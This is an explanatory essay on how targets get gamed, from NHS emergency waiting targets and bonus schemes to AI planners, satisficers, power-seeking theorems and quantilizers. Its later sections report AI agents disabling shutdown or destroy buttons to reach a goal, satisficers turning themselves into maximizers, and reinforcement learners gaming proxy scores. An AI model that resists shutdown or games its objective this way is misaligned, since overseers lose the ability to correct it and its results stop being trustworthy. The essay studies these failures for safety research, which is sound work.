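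The fine added a second threshold to the four-hour limit. Under the 2011/12 rule, a hospital with 1,000 patients a week could let 50 of them stay longer than four hours without being fined, but the 51st would trigger a fine of $15,300. This threshold seems to have mattered less than the four-hour limit. Managers and doctors told Gruber and colleagues that hospitals aimed every day for the highest share of patients they could treat in time, and did not ease off once they were sure to avoid that week's fine.

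Gruber and colleagues examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a large spike in departures just before the four-hour mark. Data from a major American hospital had no such spike.

To estimate how much the target had shortened visits, the researchers needed to know when patients would have left without it, but no systematic records exist from before 2004. They inferred this from the shape of the distribution of departure times, using a method economists first developed to study how people bunch their incomes just below tax thresholds. They counted departures in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out those from 180 to 400 minutes, where the target might have changed what hospitals did. They chose the lower limit by eye, where the counts change sharply, and the upper limit so that the surplus of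 departures before four hours equalled the shortage afterwards, since every patient hurried out early is missing from a later interval. Within the excluded range, the curve gives the counterfactual distribution, an estimate of when patients would have left if the incentive had disappeared.

By this estimate, patients whose stays the target cut from over four hours to under four left 59 minutes earlier on average. The average reduction was 21 minutes for all patients in the 180–400 minute range and 7 minutes for all patients overall.

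A spike could also come from staff recording false times. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of the recorded waits, which should be evenly spread if nobody has adjusted them, and concluded that fewer than 1% of records were likely to be wrong. In addition, nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, although altering a few more records would have saved them the fines. Earlier figures look less reliable. Bevan and Hood report that 96% of patients left within four hours in 2004/05 according to official figures, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember their waits, but the gap of 19 percentage points is large.

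### Ambulances outside the door

Bevan and Hood collected examples of gaming from the first years of the target. Because the clock started when a patient entered the department, some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and classifying them as beds.

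The worst harm they describe came from a target for first appointments at a hospital's eye department. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. England was the only part of the United Kingdom with star ratings. By March 2003, almost nobody on its waiting lists for planned hospital treatment had waited over a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

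Nobody systematically audited the data, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine or how common gaming was. Their examples of gaming come from scattered inquiries, in which between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined had gamed a target.

### Fewer deaths

Gruber and colleagues also estimated how the target affected patients' treatment and survival. They could not simply compare death rates for stays under and over four hours, because the patients who stay longest tend to be sicker. Moving some of them to stays under four hours raises the death rate for those shorter stays, even if the target has no effect on anyone's health.

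They therefore calculated the death rate that this mixing alone would produce. Suppose that 70% of the patients who leave in the fourth hour would have left then anyway, and that 2.5% of them die within 30 days. Without the target, the other 30% would have left later, and 3.5% of them would have died. Mixing alone then gives a death rate of 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.8%. If the observed rate is 2.4%, the target has prevented 4 of the 28 deaths expected per 1,000 patients, or 14%.

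The real data gave a reduction of the same size. The main estimates for the affected patients were:

| Outcome | Effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Tests in the emergency department | +4.6% |
| Admissions to a ward | +12.2% |
| Total cost over 30 days | about +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −14% |
| Deaths within a year | −3.1% |

The study found no significant increase in treatment on the wards, so the extra admissions were largely a way to meet the four-hour target. They still cost the government money because it pays hospitals for each admission. Overall, the policy cost about $43,000 for each additional year of life, slightly above the British benchmark of $28,000 to $42,000 and well below the $100,000 often used in the United States.

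Shorter waits probably explain the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do. Waits and deaths fell more among patients with more serious diagnoses, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, yet deaths fell by about as much. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons do not establish cause. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arriving.

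The mortality estimate assumes that the target did not affect patients who would have left within three hours, and that the patients it moved forward were similar to those who still stayed past the limit. The two groups matched on age and on how many had come by ambulance. The patients who were moved forward had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low. Hospitals also had little choice over which patients to move forward, because usually only three or four were approaching the limit at once.

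The study would miss any harm to people who never reached the emergency department, such as someone whose ambulance was stuck outside a hospital. It also covers hospitals that already had the staff and computer systems to track waits, so it does not measure the full effect of introducing the target in 2004.

### Why gaming did not cancel the benefit

A doctor whose patient has waited three and a half hours can meet the four-hour target by ordering a missing scan at once, making a decision sooner, or sending the patient to a ward for no medical reason. The first two probably help the patient, and the third wastes money and a bed but is rarely dangerous. The target did good because the faster treatment it produced outweighed the needless admissions.

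Gaming was also limited because each needless admission required an empty bed, and crowded wards have few. In Metoyer's grid worlds, by contrast, an agent could reset its needs at any moment without penalty, and most agents never learned the real task.

The balance may be different now. The four-hour score gives hospitals no reason to hurry patients who have already passed the limit. Only a small minority of patients stayed that long in 2011–13, but a quarter did in 2025–26.

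### Jensen's case for straight-line pay

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argued that companies should remove such cliffs from managers' pay. In a typical scheme, a manager gets no bonus below 80% of the budgeted profit, a substantial bonus at 80%, and more as profit rises, up to a cap at 120%. A manager just short of the hurdle has a reason to bring sales forward from next year. A manager who can't reach it has a reason to take next year's expenses now, because this year's bonus is already lost. Managers near the cap also gain by saving profits for next year.

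One heavy-equipment manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time, then finished them in a warehouse there at great expense. Managers also have a reason to lie when the company sets the budget, because a low forecast leads to an easy target. A sales executive at a drinks company forecast so little demand that the whole region ran out of the main product during a holiday season.

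Jensen's remedy is to make pay a straight line:

pay = salary + b × performance, where b is the same at every level of performance.

Suppose a manager expects a profit of $9.9 million this year and $10.5 million next year. If the manager gets a $100,000 bonus each year that profit reaches $10 million, moving $0.1 million of profit from next year into this year earns an extra $100,000. If the manager instead gets 1% of profits, the same move adds $1,000 to this year's pay and subtracts $1,000 from next year's. The budget no longer affects pay, so the manager has no financial reason to lie about it either.

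A smooth bonus curve can still reward managers for making results more erratic. In Jensen's example, a manager earns a bonus of $12,000 for meeting the budget exactly, $10,000 for reaching 80% of it and $20,000 for reaching 120%. Alternating between 80% and 120% earns an average of $15,000 a year, $3,000 more than meeting the budget every year.

Most of Jensen's evidence is individual cases. His estimate that reform could raise productivity by 50–100% where such schemes exist is based largely on Donald Roy's 1952 study of a single machine shop. He also accepts that straight-line pay still rewards managers for overstating their results, and cites research in which people gamed preset goals even when no money was at stake.

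### Work that nobody measures

Even when pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, the company still pays only for what it measures. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

In a simple version, a doctor divides effort between speed, x, which the hospital measures, and care, y, which it does not. The doctor values each unit of either at 3 and receives a bonus of b for each unit of speed. Effort has a cost of ½(x² + y² + xy), so more work on one task makes the other more tiring. The doctor does best by choosing

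x = 2 + 4b/3 and y = 2 − 2b/3.

Suppose that patients need both, so the value of treatment is x times y:

| Bonus per unit of speed | Speed | Care | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus for speed helps patients, but a large one harms them badly, even though pay rises linearly with speed and there is no threshold to exploit. If an hour of work is equally tiring whether it goes to speed or care, even a small bonus draws all the effort away from care, so a fixed salary is best when care is essential.

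Bevan and Hood conclude from the model that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will prevent serious distortion. The eye department is a clear example, because it had good data on first appointments but no target for follow-ups.

One advantage of a threshold over a linear reward is that once a patient is sure to leave within four hours, a doctor gains nothing by going faster and can spend the remaining time on care. A hospital paid for every minute saved would gain by sending a patient home after two hours instead of two and a half, even if the doctor hadn't finished. Jensen's remedy, the linear reward, removes the incentive to shift results across the threshold, but it extends the pressure for speed to every patient.

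### Targets that rise with performance

If this year's result determines next year's target, doing well this year makes the next target harder to meet. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's observation that a wise Soviet factory director would fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%. They also cite evidence of the same effect in the NHS's cost targets in the 1990s.

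One of the current emergency targets is based on the previous year's performance. NHS England wants a higher share of patients to leave A&E within 12 hours in 2026/27 than in 2025/26, with further increases each year to 2028/29. A trust that could raise its share from 90% to 94% at once might find the target easier to meet if it improved by one point a year for four years instead.

Setting the same target for all trusts, such as treating 82% of patients within four hours, mostly avoids the ratchet, but it gives a trust well above 82% little reason to improve. Bevan and Hood point out that fixing either problem tends to worsen the other. Straight-line pay avoids both problems, but only if the employer doesn't lower the rate after a good year.

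### Averages, audits and undisclosed measures

Suppose that a doctor has time to shorten one patient's visit by 20 minutes. The gain to the hospital's score depends on how it counts waits:

| Patient would otherwise leave after | Four-hour limit | Limits at 4 and 12 hours | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | nothing | nothing | 20 minutes |
| 4 h 10 min | one patient | one patient | 20 minutes |
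| 5 h | nothing | nothing | 20 minutes |
| 12 h 10 min | nothing | one patient | 20 minutes |

A second limit gives the hospital a reason to help some patients who have missed the first, but if a patient has waited five hours, the hospital still gets no extra credit for treating them right away rather than several hours later. Jensen similarly expects bonuses with several tiers to reduce gaming but not end it.

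An average waiting time counts every minute equally and has no cutoff, but a hospital can lower it by attracting more patients with trivial complaints. Using an average can also make false records harder to detect. Investigators found that a third of England's ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes, which left a spike at the limit. If services had been judged on their average response time, staff could have taken a minute off every record without leaving a spike.

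From 2019 to 2023, fourteen trusts tried new measures, including the average wait, and stopped reporting four-hour performance, according to NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions*. The national figures have included these trusts' four-hour results again since June 2023, and the four-hour standard remains in force.

Random audits deter false records if the penalty is large enough. In 2011/12 a false time could save a hospital a $300 fine. If auditors had checked one record in 100, the penalty for a false one would have had to exceed $30,000 to make cheating unprofitable. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public auditor, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. But an audit of records won't catch a needless admission if the hospital has recorded the patient's time correctly. Waits in ambulances need to be timed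 separately, and NHS England now asks hospitals to take over patients from ambulance crews within about 15 minutes.

Bevan and Hood also recommend keeping some details of the measurement secret until afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. They give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A later analysis showed that statistical monitoring of deaths could have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the alarm threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

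They present no trial of undisclosed measures in hospitals, and managers can hardly plan for a standard they don't know. Secrecy about timing is easier to justify, because a hospital that doesn't know which week will count cannot bring in extra staff just for that week. Measuring all the time also prevents this. NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions 2026-27* (2026) covers every month of the year, so hospitals no longer have a measurement week to prepare for, although they still know when each patient's four hours will run out.

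## A planning agent told to achieve a given amount and no more

A planning agent uses a model of the world to compare whole courses of action before it acts. Like any capped objective, an instruction to achieve at least a certain amount gives the agent no reason to avoid doing more. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several colleagues have therefore designed planners that try to avoid both falling short of an amount and exceeding it. They did so partly because of an argument that "at least" targets give no protection at all.

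### A satisficer may build a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent that accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least 9 paperclips, such as a 90% chance of ten. A program that maximizes the expected number will do at least as well as any other, so if any plan reaches 9, handing the job to a maximizer does too. If the agent can rewrite itself, turning itself into a maximizer may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan of its own.

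Usually this shows only that the agent would accept becoming a maximizer. If its present plan already reaches its target of 9 paperclips, staying as it is would be equally acceptable. But one reader of Armstrong's post found a case in which it has to change. In a game show, the agent gets 8 paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, the host offers it 9 and, if it refuses those, 10. A satisficer takes the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so it expects 9. The agent can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer before the show or committing itself to act like one.

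Other readers pointed out that the agent could also build a separate program to gather resources for it. The agent might then stop while the program kept gathering them.

The agent's behavior depends on whether the cap applies to the average number of paperclips or to each outcome. An agent told to reach an average of at least nine would accept a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. If the cap applies to each outcome before averaging, so that ten paperclips count no more than nine, the gamble is almost worthless. But an agent that maximizes this capped average still tries to make its probability of getting at least nine as high as possible.

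### Counting the paperclips again

*Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure after its first count that it has met the target, and each recount, with any repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent with no other use for its resources keeps recounting indefinitely.

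A small penalty for each recount would stop the agent from recounting indefinitely. If the penalty were equivalent to losing half a percentage point of its chance of success, the agent would recount once and quit. A deadline also helps, because nothing the agent does afterwards can change whether it met the target, but it can still use up resources before the deadline. The designer could also tell the agent that a 99% chance of success is enough, but that would make it a satisficer again, and Armstrong's argument would apply.

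### Why a modest goal may still call for resources

An agent may also need resources, or freedom from interference, even to reach a modest target. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being switched off before it finishes and is otherwise sure to succeed. If it needs an 85% chance of success, it can ignore the switch, but if it needs 95%, it has to make a shutdown less likely, perhaps by disabling the switch.

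*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies how common incentives to seek power are. In one example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer chooses death under two and survives under the other four.

A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always has two to choose from. Both are fruit under two of the six assignments, and under the other four one is fruit and the other is death. On average it survives two-thirds of the time, the same rate as the maximizer.

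Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then for any values assigned to the outcomes, at least n times as many rearrangements of those values favour the larger set as the smaller. This holds for any rule that depends only on the expected values of the available options, including satisficing. An agent that stays active and holds resources can usually reach more outcomes, so most goals favour doing both. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choices in this way, and they expect more capable training methods to produce more retargetable agents.

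The theorem counts possible goals, so it implies little about any particular one. An agent that picked one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random would also survive two-thirds of the time. The theorem does show that weaker optimization is not enough to remove the tendency, but it does not cover agents that choose among acceptable plans by criteria other than expected value, as Heitzig's group proposes.

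### Passing a target from step to step

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) replace the reward with one or more metrics, such as pieces of fruit bought and euros spent, where more is not necessarily better. Each step adds something to each metric, and the user specifies which expected totals are acceptable. For example, the user might ask for ten apples or oranges in any combination, at no more than €1 each on average.

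The acceptable totals must form a convex set, which means any mixture of two acceptable totals is also acceptable. The SatisfIA project, through which Heitzig's group develops these agents, gives the example of keeping global warming between 0 and 2 degrees without reducing the world's GDP.

The planner then works as follows:

1. Starting from the end and working backwards, it calculates which expected totals it can still reach from each state and after each action.
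2. In its current state, it gives each candidate action an aspiration, a set of totals that it can reach after that action. It chooses probabilities for the actions so that the mixture of their aspirations lies within the current one.
3. It picks an action at random with those probabilities. It then gives each possible next state an aspiration that it can reach from there, so that the average, including whatever the step itself adds, lies within the action's aspiration.
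4. It acts, sees which state it is in, adopts that state's aspiration and goes back to step 2.

The planner sets only aspirations it can reach, so if the first one is reachable and the model is correct, the expected total is acceptable.

Take a single metric, a target of 6 and two actions, worth 4 and 12. If p is the probability of taking the second action, then

12p + 4(1 − p) = 6, which gives p = 1/4.

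The planner takes the action worth 4 three times out of four and the action worth 12 the rest of the time.

Step 3 matters when chance affects the result. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a poor market, where the agent can get 0 to 8 apples, or a rich one, where it can get 8 to 16. The action can then yield 4 to 12 apples on average. If the agent kept its target of 6 in both markets, it would get 6 apples in the poor one but at least 8 in the rich one, for an average of at least 7. Because 6 is a quarter of the way from 4 to 12, the agent instead aims a quarter of the way up each market's range, for 2 apples in the poor market and 10 in the rich one, which average 6. The general method also allows targets of 4 and 8, which average 6 with less variation.

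With one metric, the reachable totals form an interval between what a minimizer and a maximizer would get, so the planner has to work out the maximizing policy just to know what is possible. With several metrics, they form a complicated shape, and the planner works inside a simpler one. For two metrics, this is a triangle whose corners are the totals of three reference policies, and for d metrics it has d + 1 corners. At each step, the planner shifts the set of acceptable totals into the new shape and shrinks the set if it doesn't fit.

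The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, whereas the number of possible policies grows exponentially. In tests on random tree-shaped worlds, the number of attempts needed to find suitable corners was roughly proportional to the number of metrics, but Dima and colleagues could not prove that this holds in general.

### What a correct average allows

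In the example with actions worth 4 and 12, the average total is 6, but no single attempt gives 6. The average squared miss is 12 (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 36). A planner that minimized the squared miss would always take the action worth 4, for a squared miss of 4.

The misses matter little if the task is a weekly trip to buy apples, because they roughly cancel over a year. But a planner told to return the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial temperature could get the average right by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between an ice age and runaway warming.

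The guarantee also doesn't keep the planner away from exploits. If the action worth 12 is an exploit, the planner takes it a quarter of the time, whereas a planner that minimized the squared miss would avoid it. Armstrong's worry also applies, because the action worth 12 could be to build a maximizer. If a third action were worth exactly 6, the planner could meet its target without using an exploit or building a maximizer, but the guarantee doesn't require it to choose that action.

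Sometimes the planner has to maximize for a while. If an action leaves it able to get at most 4, it must then get all 4 to keep the average at 6. If an action guarantees it at least 12, it must then get as little as possible.

All this assumes that the planner has a correct model with finitely many states and never returns to a state it has left. Including the time in the description of each state ensures that it never returns to one, but errors in the model are harder to avoid. If the action that the model values at 12 really yields 20, the average is 8. The metric also has to be right, just as a thermostat's sensor does.

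### Choosing among acceptable actions

There are usually many ways to meet a target, so the planner can choose a careful one. At each step it picks a preferred action by whatever criterion the designer likes, finds other actions to balance it, and gives the preferred action the highest probability that the target allows. For example, if the target is an average of 6 and the available actions are worth 4, 6 and 12, a planner that prefers the 6 can take it every time, but one that prefers the 12 can take it only a quarter of the time and must take the 4 otherwise.

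Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria:

| Criterion | Actions it favours |
|---|---|
| Variance | those that keep the total close to its average |
| Information gain | those that improve the agent's model |
| Disordering potential | those that leave the agent less able to make the future unpredictable |
| Distance from a default policy | those that people or other trusted agents would probably take |

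The disordering potential is the entropy, or unpredictability, that the future would have if the agent tried to make it as unpredictable as possible. In a world without chance, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different futures open to the agent, which is about 0.7 for a state with two possible futures and 6.9 for one with 1,000. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem suggests that most goals favour the state with 1,000 futures, whereas this criterion counts against that state.

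A planner that strictly minimized such a criterion would be optimizing another imperfect measure. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend a softer rule, in which the probability of picking an action falls exponentially with its combined penalty:

probability ∝ exp(−β × penalty)

β sets how strongly the planner favors actions with lower penalties. With β = 1 and two actions with penalties of 1 and 3, it picks the action with the lower penalty 88% of the time. Dima and colleagues also regard random choice among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This assumes harmful actions are rare among those that meet the target.

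The paper does not prove that any of these criteria prevents harm. The criteria also depend on the model, so if it leaves out the neighbours, the planner cannot account for harm to them. Some critics of the project think that conflicting goals are a bigger problem than maximization. An agent with the goal of making only a few trillion paperclips may still gain by disabling the people who would stop it. Heitzig's group presents aspirations as one possible ingredient of safety, not a complete solution. Agents that accept only harmless tasks would need a further safeguard.

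### Learning to hit a target

Heitzig's group tried to train agents to meet targets before it turned to planning. In 2023, an intern in the group adapted Q-learning, which predicts future reward the same way DQN does.

The first version used a setting, λ, for how far between its worst and best action the agent should aim at every step. In bandit tasks, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards, the average total reward rose in proportion to λ, as expected from theory. In a small boat-racing game the relationship looked quadratic, and the results in an empty grid with an exit were similar but noisier. This nonlinearity makes λ hard to use. In one two-step example the average total is 20λ², so aiming halfway at each step gives 5 out of a possible 20.

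Later versions let the user choose the total. One subtracted each reward from the target. This can go wrong when a reward is unexpectedly large, because an agent with a target of 10 that has just received 15 may have no way to lose 5. Another rescaled the target at each step, much as the planner does in the two markets. In theory this gives the right average, but in practice subtraction was more reliable.

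The learners' early estimates of future reward were too low. In the bandit tasks, agents began each episode with the most rewarding actions and overshot. With more training, they learned to avoid reward late in the episode to bring the total back down. An improved version, which learned upper and lower estimates separately, still underestimated rewards after 100,000 training steps. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the bandit and boat-racing tasks, but the improved version still performed poorly in the empty grid.

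Like a constant error in a proxy score, such underestimates can hurt an agent with a target even when they would not hurt a maximizer. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 12, but the agent estimates them at 2 and 6. If its target is 6, it always takes the second action and gets 12, just as a maximizer would.

The group then moved to planning with a known model, which separates choosing actions from the difficulties of learning. Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments with a single metric suggesting that agents can also learn the reference policies the planner needs.

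### From targets to human power

Heitzig's more recent work returns to maximization, but in a weaker form and with a different quantity. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The system needs a model of how people behave when they have various goals, but doesn't have to know which goals they have.

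They measure a person's power in bits:

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

Each C is the person's chance of reaching one possible goal. Someone who is sure to reach whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of reaching whichever one they choose has 0 bits, because squaring the chances gives less weight to goals the person is less likely to reach.

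In a small grid world, a robot trained on this objective shared the space with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though it never learned where the person wanted to go.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised objective from a list of desirable properties. The system chooses actions with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, expected after the action. With β = 5, the value they use in the grid world, an action that adds one bit is 32 times as likely as one that adds none. They keep β finite partly because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and full maximization might push those aspects to undesirable extremes.

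The paper also mentions using the measure as a constraint, for example by requiring that human power never fall below its starting level. This would be an "at least" target, and the paper notes that it might be impossible to meet.

The new objective gives the system a reason to resist interference. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the system usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or to lose too much power without its help. But for most settings of the model it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to people. Heitzig and Potham write that it is unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach, including cases where the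 system's model of people is wrong in a way that suits its objective.

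## An agent that picks at random from the best tenth of trusted actions

Dima and colleagues count random choice among adequate actions as a safety measure because they assume that few of those actions are harmful. A quantilizer also chooses at random, but only from actions the designer already has some reason to trust, which puts an exact limit on the harm it can add. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, in its 2015 announcement *New paper*.

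A quantilizer needs a proxy score, a base distribution and a fraction q. The base distribution might consist of the actions a person would take in the same situation, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction q of the probability, and picks from that part at random:

Q(a) = D(a)/q if action a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

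Here D(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1, an agent can draw 100 actions from the base distribution and pick one of the ten best at random. An action with a base probability of 0.1% appears among the 100 draws 0.1 times on average, and the agent picks each draw with a probability of at most 1/10. The agent therefore takes that action with a probability of at most 1%, which is ten times the base probability.

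### A limit on hidden harm

Let c(a) be the hidden harm of action a, meaning the amount by which its score overstates its true value. If c(a) is never negative, the proof takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a,

so Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The first line follows from the definition of Q. Multiplying both sides by the hidden harm and summing over all actions gives the second. The average hidden harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or how high they score.

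Quantilizing also helps with Armstrong's worry that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. MIRI points out that maximizing isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If people would hand a job to a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000.

No other rule can guarantee the same limit on harm and reach a higher average score. Suppose a rule takes some action more than ten times as often as the base distribution does. If all the hidden harm lies in that action, the rule's average harm is more than ten times that of the base distribution. To guarantee a factor of ten against every pattern of harm, a rule must therefore keep each action within ten times its base probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets the highest average score under that cap, because it takes the top-scoring action at ten times its base probability,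 then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

A designer might instead add a bonus for familiarity to each action's score and have the agent take the action with the highest total. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that such an agent has no comparable guarantee. It takes one action with certainty, so if that action has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, its probability ratio is 1,000, however heavily the bonus is weighted. When actions vary continuously, each exact action has a base probability of zero and the possible harm is unlimited. The bonus may not steer the agent away from an obvious exploit either. If the 999 ordinary actions in the earlier example are all different, each is as rare as the exploit, so they all get the same bonus and the agent takes the exploit.

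*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a trade-off of this kind to choose among a language model's responses. It lowers the scores of responses that look unusual for the model, then picks the response with the highest adjusted score. This works if the penalty is large wherever the score is too high and small for good responses. The protection therefore depends on how well the penalty matches the score's errors, whereas a quantilizer's limit holds even if nobody can tell where those errors are.

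### The 1,000 actions again

In the example of 1,000 actions, the exploit scores 100, has a true value of −1,000 and makes up 0.1% of draws from the base distribution. Its hidden harm is 1,100, which averages 1.1 over that distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the exploit 1% of the time, so its average hidden harm is 11, which is the theorem's upper bound. The rest of the time it takes an ordinary action worth about 9.5. The quantilizer's average true value is therefore −0.6, worse than that of imitating the base distribution.

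| q | Chance of the exploit | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.22% | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 19.0 | −91 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100 | −1,000 |

If the agent picks at random from the best fraction q of trusted actions, the average true value is roughly 10 − 5q − 1/q, where 10 − 5q is the average for ordinary actions and 1/q is the loss from the exploit. This average is highest at q ≈ 0.45, where it is about 5.5. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the loss would be 0.1/q, the best q would be about 0.14, and the average would rise to 8.6. Picking from the best tenth would then be close to ideal.

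An agent that accepts the first draw scoring at least 8 is a quantilizer. About 20% of draws score that high, and the agent picks each of them in proportion to its base probability, so q ≈ 0.2. The same is true of Simon's house seller, provided the offers arrive in random order. But a satisficer fixes the score it will accept, which determines q, whereas a quantilizer fixes q and lets the threshold adjust. If the satisficer raises its threshold from 8 to just above 10, q falls from 0.2 to 0.001 and it always takes the exploit.

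Giving the exploit an ordinary score also has little effect on a quantilizer. With q = 0.45, it averages about 5.5 whether the exploit scores 100 or 8, whereas the agent with a target range of 7.5 to 8.5 dropped from 8.0 to −2.0 when the exploit scored 8 instead of 100. Excluding the highest-scoring actions works better if the designer knows that exploits have extreme scores. Otherwise, it loses some of the value of legitimate actions.

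### When imitation or maximization is safer

The proof assumes that no action is better than its score suggests. Carey drops this assumption and asks which strategy then has the best guarantee. An action's hidden value is its true value minus its score, so hidden harm is negative hidden value. Carey assumes only that hidden value averages at least −k over the base distribution. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something important out of the score should demonstrate it instead.

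If no action has a hidden value above some limit b, where b is at least 0, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any strategy with the same largest probability ratio:

average true value ≥ average score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1, q = 0.1 and b = 0, the true value can fall short of the score by at most 10 on average. With b = 2, the maximum rises to 28, because hidden benefits in some actions can offset hidden harm in others. For example, nine-tenths of the base distribution might have a hidden value of 2 and the top-scoring tenth a hidden value of −28. The overall average is still −1, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take only the harmful actions.

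The result changes if hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits do not. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and k is again 1. The guaranteed averages are then:

| Worst hidden value of any action | Imitation | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |
| −8 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 |

Carey proves that when only hidden harm is limited, either maximizing or imitating always has the best guarantee, so the quantilizer is never the best choice. Maximizing is better when the worst case is mild, and imitating is better when it is severe.

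If hidden value has no limit in either direction, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some actions more often than the base distribution does and others less often. The actions it takes more often could have an enormous hidden harm that is offset in the base distribution by an equally enormous benefit from the others. The base distribution would then look fine on average, while the strategy would do great harm in expectation.

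This is a serious restriction, because ordinary behaviour often has benefits that nobody thought to score. A doctor's routine question about allergies adds nothing to a score for speed, but occasionally saves a life. A quantilizer that copied the fastest tenth of consultations might leave out most of those questions. MIRI likewise says that quantilizers do poorly in situations where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

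### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games for which people had recorded their play:

| Game | Proxy score | True score | Recorded games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | how far right the car is | minus the time taken to finish | 901 |
| Hopper | how far the robot leans forward | time before falling plus distance | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | points | points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

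For each game, an imitator learned to copy all the recordings, while each quantilizer learned to copy only those with the best proxy scores, with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top 1%. A third kind of agent learned to maximize the proxy score by reinforcement learning and gamed it every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the upper-right bumpers.

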